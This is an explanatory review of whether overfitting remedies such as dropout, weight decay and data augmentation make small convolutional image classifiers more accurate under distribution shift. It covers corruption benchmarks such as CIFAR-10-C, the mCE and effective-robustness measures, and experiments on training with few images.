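# Do overfitting remedies make small convolutional image classifiers robust to distribution shift?

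## Overfitting, small networks and test images that differ from training

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its output depends on numbers called parameters, which are set by training on labelled example images. Networks with few parameters need little memory and computation, so engineers use them on phones, cameras, vehicles and medical devices. The survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) describes the use of MobileNet, a family of such networks, in diagnostic tools and object recognition on mobile robots.

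Small convolutional image classifiers can overfit, which means that they classify their training images much more accurately than new ones. Engineers have many remedies for this and usually judge them by accuracy on a standard test set, whose images come from the same source as the training images. A camera in fog produces images unlike those in either set. Experiments are needed to show whether remedies that raise accuracy on the standard test set also help when images are noisy, blurred, badly lit or from another source, and many of the relevant experiments used much larger networks than those that run on a phone.

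### How a network learns to classify

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers with three channels (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a small square of weights, the kernel, across this grid. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath and adds up the products and a constant:

$$O_{m,n}=b+\sum_{k=1}^{C}\;\sum_{0\le p,q<r} w_{k,p,q}\; I_{k,\,m+p,\,n+q}$$

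Here $I$ is the input with $C$ channels, $w$ holds the weights of a kernel $r$ pixels wide and high, $b$ is a constant, and $O_{m,n}$ is the output at row $m$ and column $n$. The output is large where the image patch resembles the kernel's pattern, such as an edge. A layer has many kernels, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero. After every layer or two, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps. Later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input, so edges can combine into parts of objects. The network ends with dense layers, in which every input connects to every output. The last dense layer gives a score $s_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $\hat p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.

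A convolutional layer has relatively few parameters because each kernel uses the same weights at every position. A layer with $F$ kernels of size $r \times r$ and $C$ input channels has $(r^2C+1)F$ parameters, so 64 kernels of 3×3 on a colour image have 1,792. A dense layer of 512 units on a colour image of only 32×32 pixels has over 1.57 million.

Training starts from random parameters. The network classifies a small batch of training images, and a loss function measures how wrong its probabilities are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the batch. Back-propagation then computes the gradient $g$, which is how much the loss would change with each parameter, and the optimiser moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta g_t$, where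 $\eta$ is the learning rate. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch.

### What overfitting looks like

Developers divide their images into three sets. They use only the training images to set the network's parameters, and they use the validation images to make choices such as when to stop training or how many layers to include. They set the test images aside until those choices are final, because they would overestimate the network's performance if the test images influenced the choices.

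In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) show the typical course of overfitting in a short experiment. They trained a network of six convolutional layers for ten epochs and set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation.

| Epoch (counted from 0) | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
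|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.806 | 1.500 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 66.9% |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 73.7% |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.773 | 74.8% |
| 8 | 0.225 | 0.949 | 74.3% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 1.126 | 73.6% |

Both losses fall at first. From about epoch 4, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then climbs, which is the mark of overfitting. Accuracy drops only a little more than one point from its peak, because cross-entropy depends on how confident the network is in a wrong answer and accuracy does not. An image adds 2.3 to the summed loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if the probability is 0.001, but either case is one error when accuracy is calculated. So the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes without making many more of them. This was a single run, and Erkek and colleagues recommend repeating it with several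 random seeds.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the standard test set, and the generalisation gap is training accuracy minus clean accuracy. A remedy for overfitting, or regularisation, is any change to the training or the model intended to raise accuracy on unseen images from the training distribution.

### CIFAR and ImageNet

Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Its test set has 1,000 randomly selected images from each class (Alex Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 is the same size and has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both datasets by labelling part of a larger collection of tiny images.

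ImageNet is much larger. The commonly used version comes from a yearly competition, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that it has 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check the labels. They collected the validation and test images in the same way as the training images and split them at random.

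Test images selected at random from the same collection as the training images do not differ from them systematically. This makes the test fair, but it also means that a high score does not show how well the classifier will perform when the camera, the weather or the country changes.

### When the images change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a system's training data and that of the data it receives later. Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a safety-engineering review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, both distinguish three kinds of shift.

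In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$, the correct label for a given image, stays the same. This happens when a network trained on daytime photographs is used at night. In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the images within each class look the same as before. For example, CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of frogs and automobiles, while a roadside camera records more automobiles than frogs. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, and so does $p(y\mid x)$. For example, CIFAR-10 labels SUVs as automobiles, but a toll operator who charges them as trucks needs the label "truck" for the same photograph.

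Hodge and colleagues identify four reasons that inputs may differ from the training data: faults in the system, such as a camera that has begun to blur; conditions outside the design range, such as unexpectedly heavy fog or rain; training data that over-represent some situations because others are expensive or dangerous to photograph; and use in a new place, such as when a car built for American roads is imported into the United Kingdom. Adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a small alteration to an image to cause an error, are a separate problem with its own literature.

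Dive into Deep Learning describes a company building self-driving cars that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. Testing on more images from the engine would not have revealed the problem. The textbook doesn't name the company or give figures, so the story is only an illustration, but the mechanism is clear. The texture was a shortcut feature, an image property that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it under shift.

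Two more quantities are therefore necessary. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on test images from a different distribution with the same classes, and shift degradation is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. No training method can keep the degradation low for every conceivable shift, so claims about robustness apply only to particular kinds of shift. In the textbook's example, all cats and dogs swap labels overnight while the pictures stay the same, and a classifier cannot detect the change from the images.

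### What "small" means

Here, a small network is a convolutional classifier with at most about 5 million parameters, and MobileNet is the standard example. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) splits each convolution into two steps. The first filters each input channel with its own kernel, and the second combines the channels with a 1×1 convolution. For an $r \times r$ kernel and $N$ output channels, this cuts the computation to a fraction $1/N + 1/r^2$ of the original, or eight to nine times less for 3×3 kernels. The full MobileNet has 4.2 million parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 29.3 million and 71.7% for the same design with ordinary convolutions. Versions with fewer channels per layer are smaller but less accurate, down to 50.6% at 0.5 million parameters. VGG16, a well-known older network, is 32 times as large as the full MobileNet.

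Other designs are even smaller. *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) reports 0.825 million parameters for SqueezeNet1.1, 1.46 million for ShuffleNetV2 and 1.72 million for MobileNetV3-Small on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It also includes EfficientNetV2-S, which has about 20 million parameters and is too large for the definition above. This literature uses "lightweight" loosely, so parameter count is a better guide to size.

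### The remedies

Weight decay penalises large parameters. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread. Early stopping ends training around when the validation loss stops falling. Label smoothing replaces the all-or-nothing target for each image with a slightly softer one. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as flipped, cropped, recoloured or noisy ones. It includes erasing methods such as Cutout, which blank out a random patch of the image, and mixing methods such as mixup and CutMix, which combine two images and their labels. Pruning deletes parameters, quantisation stores them with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Engineers use these three methods mainly to make networks smaller, but they can also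 affect how well a network classifies new images.

dos Santos and Papa (2022), in *Avoiding Overfitting*, sort such methods by where they act: on the input image, inside the network, or on the label. About 44% of the work in their survey acts on the input. They describe regularisation as the set of techniques that aim to reduce error on data outside the training set, and by that standard the gains can be large. An early baseline on Krizhevsky's page had a CIFAR-10 test error of 18% without data augmentation and 11% with it. Both figures are for clean images.

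### A recent ablation on CIFAR-10

An ablation study changes or removes parts of a system and measures the effect. Khatti Dizabadi (2026), in *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, carried one out on a network that is small by any definition. It has six convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64, 64, 128 and 128 kernels, max-pooling after every second one, seven batch-normalisation layers, four dropout layers and a dense layer of 128 units, for a total of 552,874 parameters. All but the last of the 17 steps used a reduced CIFAR-10 of 25,000 training and 5,000 test images. The main results were these:

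| Configuration | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, 25 epochs | 79.50% |
| 50 epochs | 81.64% |
| 100 epochs | 83.36% |
| 200 epochs | 84.60% |
| First three dropout and last two max-pooling layers removed | 74.40% |
| Fewer convolutional layers | 69.88% |
| Much deeper redesign | 70.66% |
| Twice the kernels, learning rate lowered late in training | 84.48% |
| Weighted combination of three of the networks | 86.38% |

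Longer training was the most dependable improvement. In the earlier experiment by Erkek and colleagues, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 6, but their network lacked the dropout and batch normalisation that this one had. The contrast fits the idea that these remedies let a small network learn for longer before it overfits, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Khatti Dizabadi removed most of the dropout and the last two pooling layers in one step, so either change could have caused the drop to 74.40%. The size of the network probably changed as well. If each convolution preserves the height and width of its input, the layers listed above have exactly 552,874 parameters, with 2,048 values entering the dense layer. Without those pooling layers, 32,768 values enter it, and the total rises eightfold to about 4.49 million, which makes the comparison a poor test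 of what dropout does. The paper also gives no epoch count for this configuration, so the drop is 5.1 points from the 25-epoch network or 10.2 from the 200-epoch one.

Each configuration was run once. With 5,000 test images, sampling error alone is about ±1 percentage point for each figure, and random starting parameters add an unknown amount. The difference between 84.60% and 84.48% is therefore too small to rank those two configurations, but the gap between 79.50% and 84.60% is large enough to take seriously. Khatti Dizabadi acknowledges that the study did not repeat trials and used only one dataset.

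None of the 17 steps involved a shifted image. Someone choosing a network for an outdoor camera would learn that 200 epochs beat 25 on clean photographs, but not whether the extra 175 epochs help, hurt or make no difference when the lens is dirty. This omission is common. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026), a much more careful comparison of small networks, does not measure accuracy under shift either, though it measures three kinds of accuracy score, parameter count, storage, computation, delay on two processors and peak memory.

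Accuracy on clean images can be a poor substitute for that missing number. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters. The mobile designs ShuffleNet and MnasNet both exceed 97% accuracy on clean images, but on artificially corrupted images their error is 1.55 and 1.85 times that of VGG16, the two worst results of the nine. SqueezeNet, another very small design, has 1.10 times VGG16's error, so small size alone does not explain the poor results.

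## How performance on shifted images is measured

The scores in *uTHCD-C* compare each network's errors on corrupted images with those of a reference network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this kind of score and two sets of corrupted test images, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Much of the later work on noisy, blurred or badly lit images relies on these two sets.

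### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by writing programs that apply 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This gives 75 altered copies of each image, or 3.75 million in total, all with their original labels. The table lists each corruption with AlexNet's error on it, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet is an older network with about 60 million parameters, and its error on clean images is 43.5%.

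| Group | Corruptions, with AlexNet's error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6%), shot (89.4%), impulse (92.3%) |
| Blur | defocus (82.0%), frosted glass (82.6%), motion (78.6%), zoom (79.8%) |
| Weather | snow (86.7%), frost (82.7%), fog (81.9%), brightness (56.5%) |
| Digital | contrast (85.3%), elastic distortion (64.6%), pixelation (71.8%), JPEG compression (60.7%) |

Many of these corruptions imitate a specific cause. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, impulse noise scatters wrong pixels as bit errors do, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so the fog differs from image to image. The severities cover a wide range. The mildest impulse noise leaves a frog easy to recognise, while the strongest nearly destroys the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images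 as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has a little JPEG damage.

CIFAR-10-C treats the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the same way. Its 19 corruptions are the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions plus speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation. ImageNet-C has these last four as a separate set, so that researchers can tune a method without using the 15 corruptions they will report results on.

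Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, but allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ordinary cropping and mirroring. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, show why this rule matters. They corrupted MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and tested a simple CNN on it. Its accuracy was 99.22% on clean digits and averaged 91.21% over 15 corruptions. They then fine-tuned the network on digits from a larger pool of 31 corruptions. Training on 30 of them and testing on the one left out raised average accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.7%, while training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%. The 98.0% figure therefore overstates how well the network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

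### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $\bar E_c(f)$ be the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error divides it by AlexNet's average for the same corruption:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error puts hard and easy corruptions on a similar scale, since an error of 60% would be excellent for impulse noise and poor for brightness. Papers on CIFAR-10-C often skip this step and report the plain average error.

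Relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the corruptions. An example with two invented networks and only two corruptions shows how these scores can rank networks differently. The errors under corruption are averages over the five severities.

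| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 40% | 28% |
| Error with Gaussian noise | 75% | 84% |
| Error with changed brightness | 50% | 42% |
| Average error on corrupted images | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| CE, Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| CE, brightness | 88.5% | 74.3% |
| **mCE** | **86.6%** | **84.6%** |
| Relative CE, Gaussian noise | 77.6% | 124.2% |
| Relative CE, brightness | 76.9% | 107.7% |
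| **Relative mCE** | **77.3%** | **115.9%** |

For network A and Gaussian noise, the corruption error is 75/88.6 = 84.7%, and the relative corruption error is (75 − 40)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 77.6%. Network A is better on Gaussian noise and on relative mCE. Network B is better on brightness and on mCE, even though it makes slightly more mistakes on the corrupted images overall. Its mCE is better because AlexNet has a lower error rate on brightness than on Gaussian noise, so each point of error on brightness adds 1.77 points to the corruption error, compared with 1.13 points for Gaussian noise.

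mCE and relative mCE also rank real networks differently. ResNet-50 (about 26 million parameters) has an mCE of 76.7% and ResNet-18 (about 12 million) has 84.7%, so the larger network looks clearly better. But ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0% and ResNet-18 has 103.9%, which puts ResNet-18 slightly ahead. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy.

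Relative mCE has a serious flaw as a target. A program that guessed at random would have about the same error rate on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE would be about zero, far better than that of any network in the study. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the clean error.

An average such as mCE can hide a severe weakness on one corruption, as it does for SqueezeNet, the one very small network in the main comparison. SqueezeNet's clean error of 41.8% is a little better than AlexNet's, and its mCE of 104.4% is a little worse. The two networks are within a few points of each other on most corruptions, but SqueezeNet's corruption error for JPEG compression is 134%, which means an actual error of about 81% (134% of AlexNet's 60.7%). Its relative corruption error for JPEG is 229%, and leaving out that one corruption would lower its relative mCE from 117.9% to about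 110%. This weakness matters in practice because phones and cameras routinely store photographs as JPEGs.

### Accuracy and gaps

Shifted accuracy, shift degradation and the gap from training accuracy to shifted accuracy are easy to confuse. The last is the sum of two quantities defined earlier:

$$\text{training}-\text{shifted}=\underbrace{(\text{training}-\text{clean})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}+\underbrace{(\text{clean}-\text{shifted})}_{\text{shift degradation}}$$

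All of these gaps can shrink while the network gets worse. The numbers below are invented.

| | No remedy | Mild remedy | Very strong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| Shifted accuracy | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| Generalisation gap | 14 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| Shift degradation | 20 points | 21 points | 17 points |
| Training-to-shifted gap | 34 points | 29 points | 21 points |

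Every gap is smallest with the very strong remedy, but it misclassifies four more shifted images in every hundred than no remedy. The mild remedy increases the shift degradation by a point but classifies more shifted images correctly. A user of the camera cares about shifted accuracy, which is missing from a paper that reports only a gap.

### Newly collected test sets

A natural shift comes from unmodified photographs that were collected differently, rather than from a corruption program that alters existing ones. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built two well-known examples, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could. Networks still scored noticeably lower on the new images, while people did about equally well on old and new. The cause is disputed. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural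 Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) cites work that attributes the ImageNetV2 drop to statistical bias in how the new images were collected.

The size of the drop can often be predicted from clean accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers, including small CNNs such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, much larger CNNs, and older methods such as nearest neighbours. They plotted each classifier's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy and rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies close to 0% or 100%. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

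| Training images | Shifted test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, trained from scratch | Photographs from other camera traps | 0.536 |
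| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

Miller and colleagues also trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, all well above 5 million parameters, at many strengths of weight decay, and tested them after each of 350 epochs. On a second remake of the CIFAR-10 test set (CIFAR-10.2), on CINIC-10 and on images with added fog, the networks stayed on the line relating clean and shifted accuracy when the weight decay changed or training stopped earlier. For shifts of this kind, the best setting for clean accuracy is therefore also about the best for shifted accuracy. They did not vary dropout or data augmentation.

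### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy anyway, a remedy that raises both may have done nothing specific about the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the shifted accuracy that an ordinary network of the same clean accuracy would have:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

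The function $\beta$ is the line fitted to networks trained without techniques meant to improve robustness, and $\rho$ is the effective robustness. Taori and colleagues fit the line to the logarithm of the odds, which stretches the axes much as the probit does.

They illustrate the need for effective robustness with two imaginary networks, one with 80% clean and 75% shifted accuracy and the other with 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose the fitted line halves the odds of a correct answer. For the first network, 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1, which halve to 2 to 1. The expected shifted accuracy is therefore 66.7%, and the effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. For the second, 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1, which halve to 4.5 to 1. The expected shifted accuracy is 81.8%, and the effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

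The network with the higher effective robustness still classifies fewer shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with a remedy minus the shifted accuracy without it. A useful remedy needs both quantities to be positive. If the 80% network were the 90% network plus some remedy, its relative robustness would be −1 point and the remedy would not be worth using. Real remedies can also have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, networks trained on adversarial images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 the average relative robustness was −8.5 points.

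By this standard, very little helped on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which used some measure meant to make them robust. On the newly collected test sets, nearly all of them stayed close to the line. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best network they highlight lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line.

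### Where the line breaks

A simple model in *Accuracy on the Line* helps to explain when to trust the line. Two classes of images form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ chooses the class by the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its clean accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The shift rescales the centre by $\alpha$, moves it by $\beta_0$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

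$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. Without that term, the equation describes the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier.

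The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes. Pixel noise of variance $\nu^2$ adds equally in all directions, and the accuracy becomes $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+\nu^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\big)$. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can then differ in accuracy on noisy images, because one may put large weights on directions in which clean images hardly vary. According to Miller and colleagues, ridge regression, which penalises large weights as weight decay does, gives effective robustness in this setting. They tested the explanation by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This gives a theoretical reason to expect that an overfitting remedy could help specifically with noise,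 though the theory covers linear classifiers and a CNN may behave differently.

The results on hospital slides are more worrying. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new hospital. $R^2$ was only 0.39 even after averaging ten training runs for each network, so random starting parameters do not explain the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. The spread may be partly because the 85,054 test patches came from only ten slides. Shifted accuracy also became much more variable when Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with near-copies of a few images.

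*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class, can make clean and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. The paper also proves a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Fitting noise is a form of overfitting, so remedies might matter more under shift in this setting than clean accuracy would suggest.

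Effective robustness has little meaning when accuracy on the shifted images has no clear linear relationship with accuracy on the original images, because $\beta$ then poorly predicts how an ordinary network would perform on the shifted images. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is one such shift, so it is better to compare accuracy on the noisy images with and without the remedy.

### Synthetic and real corruptions

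Adding artificial fog to images is easier than photographing real fog, so it would be convenient if artificial corruptions could stand in for real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and measured their performance on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images of severity 3 and on real scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

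Average performance on the artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real scenes. The individual conditions varied a lot:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness corruption makes images brighter, so its weak relation to night driving is unsurprising. More surprisingly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that there is no need to collect real images of such shifts, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures for fog and night. A larger benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), reaches the same conclusion from the same two datasets and the same corruption severity, so it adds little independent support.

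Taori and colleagues had found a much weaker relationship in image classification, with a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The two studies differ in task and in the kind of real shift, but they also correlate different measures. Agnihotri and colleagues used raw performance, and a generally better network tends to do better on both sets of images. Taori and colleagues first removed the part of performance that clean accuracy explained. Artificial corruptions may therefore be adequate for picking the better of two very different networks but a poor guide to whether the extra robustness from a remedy will carry over to real photographs, which is the relevant question here.

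Taori and colleagues found that a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Djolonga and colleagues compared 39 networks on 23 robustness measures and found that most measures distinguished types of network little better than ImageNet accuracy alone. The most informative measures used separately collected images or video.

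Another complaint, made in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), is that ImageNet-C contains no rotations, translations or objects hidden behind other objects. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes later benchmarks that fill some of the gaps. ImageNet-C-bar and its CIFAR counterpart use ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the original ones. ImageNet-3DCC accounts for the geometry of the scene, so its fog, for instance, can thicken with distance. Continuously Changing Corruptions combines corruptions in pairs, which represents conditions such as a wet lens at dusk better than any single distortion does.

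### A fair test of a remedy

Measuring a remedy's effect requires comparing the same network, trained on the same images, with and without the remedy. Comparing SqueezeNet with AlexNet can't isolate the effect of one training choice because the two networks differ in too many ways. The versions with and without the remedy also both need enough training, because a remedy that slows learning will look bad after 25 epochs but may look good after 200.

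Each version needs several training runs from different random seeds, with the spread reported next to the average. The size of CIFAR-10-C can make results look more precise than they are. Its 750,000 test images are the same 10,000 photographs under 15 main corruptions at five severities, and a network that misclassifies an unusual photo of a frog will probably misclassify most of its corrupted copies.

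Results should be listed for each corruption as well as averaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising images before a ResNet-50 classified them, and the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. Denoising improved results on noise, so a test on noise alone would have made it look useful, but they think it worsened results on other corruptions by removing fine detail from images that had no noise.

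Some of the test corruptions should be unlike anything in the training augmentation, since a network trained on one kind of noise has an advantage on similar noise. The experiment on MNIST-C shows how large the difference can be. ImageNet-C-bar is useful for testing on unfamiliar corruptions, and the four extra corruptions should be used to choose the strength of the remedy. The results should also include clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate effective robustness. Because artificial and real shifts are only loosely related, at least one test set should consist of unaltered photographs, ideally taken under the conditions of use, with the same kind of camera and in the same kind of place.

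## When small networks overfit and when they underfit

A remedy for overfitting can only help a network that overfits, and many small networks underfit instead, meaning they cannot fit even their training images well and their training error stays high. Whether a network overfits or underfits depends on its capacity (the range of functions its parameters can express) relative to the number and variety of its training images.

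The number of parameters per training image is a rough way to compare small networks. A network with 400,000 parameters that trains on 100 images has 4,000 per image. Training can then lower the loss by fitting accidental details, such as the exact shade of sky behind one truck. MobileNetV2-Tiny, a smaller version of MobileNet with 0.75 million parameters, has about 0.6 per ImageNet training image and must distinguish 1,000 classes. It has little capacity to fit the details of single photographs and may not even have enough to learn the patterns that many photographs share.

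Training accuracy is a more direct test. Suppose one network has 99% training accuracy and 70% clean accuracy, while another has 62% and 60%. The first overfits, and closing its generalisation gap could raise clean accuracy by up to 29 points. The second underfits. Closing its gap would add at most two points, and a remedy that makes the training images harder to fit will probably lower both its training and clean accuracy.

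### Training on a few images

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, trained four small networks on reduced versions of CIFAR-10 with 10 to 1,280 images per class. Three were plain CNNs with four convolutional layers and about 27,000, 102,000 and 398,000 parameters. The fourth was ResNet-20, which has 273,000 parameters but many more layers. Brigato and Iocchi trained each network ten times on each reduced dataset and averaged its accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

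In the table, "dropout" means that each training step switched off an average of 70% of the values entering the last layer. "Augmentation" means random shifts of up to four pixels and random left-right flips.

| Network and remedy | 10 images per class | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 27,000 parameters | 27.1% | 41.8% | 50.1% | 59.4% |
| The same, dropout | 29.7% | 44.9% | 53.9% | 62.3% |
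| CNN, 398,000 parameters | 30.1% | 44.7% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| The same, dropout | 31.9% | 48.1% | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| The same, dropout and augmentation | 32.5% | 52.6% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 23.3% | 38.5% | 51.3% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-20, augmentation | 26.6% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% |

Dropout helped both CNNs in every column, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. It even helped the 27,000-parameter network trained on 12,800 images, which has about two parameters per image. Networks evidently don't stop overfitting at a sharp threshold.

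Augmentation raised the larger CNN's score by only 0.6 points with ten images per class, but by 8.2 points with 320. Overfitting must have been worst with ten images, so its severity does not reliably predict how much a remedy will help. A likely reason is that shifting and flipping ten photographs of frogs does not show the network any new kinds of frog.

The results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, fit this explanation. Brigato and Iocchi also varied brightness and contrast for this dataset, because the photographs differ widely in lighting. With only 20 images per digit, augmentation raised the larger CNN's accuracy from 44.8% to 58.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, neither remedy raised the same network's accuracy by more than about 1.5 points. With 1,280 of these pictures per class, the smallest CNN scored 87.9% with strong dropout and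 88.2% with none, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

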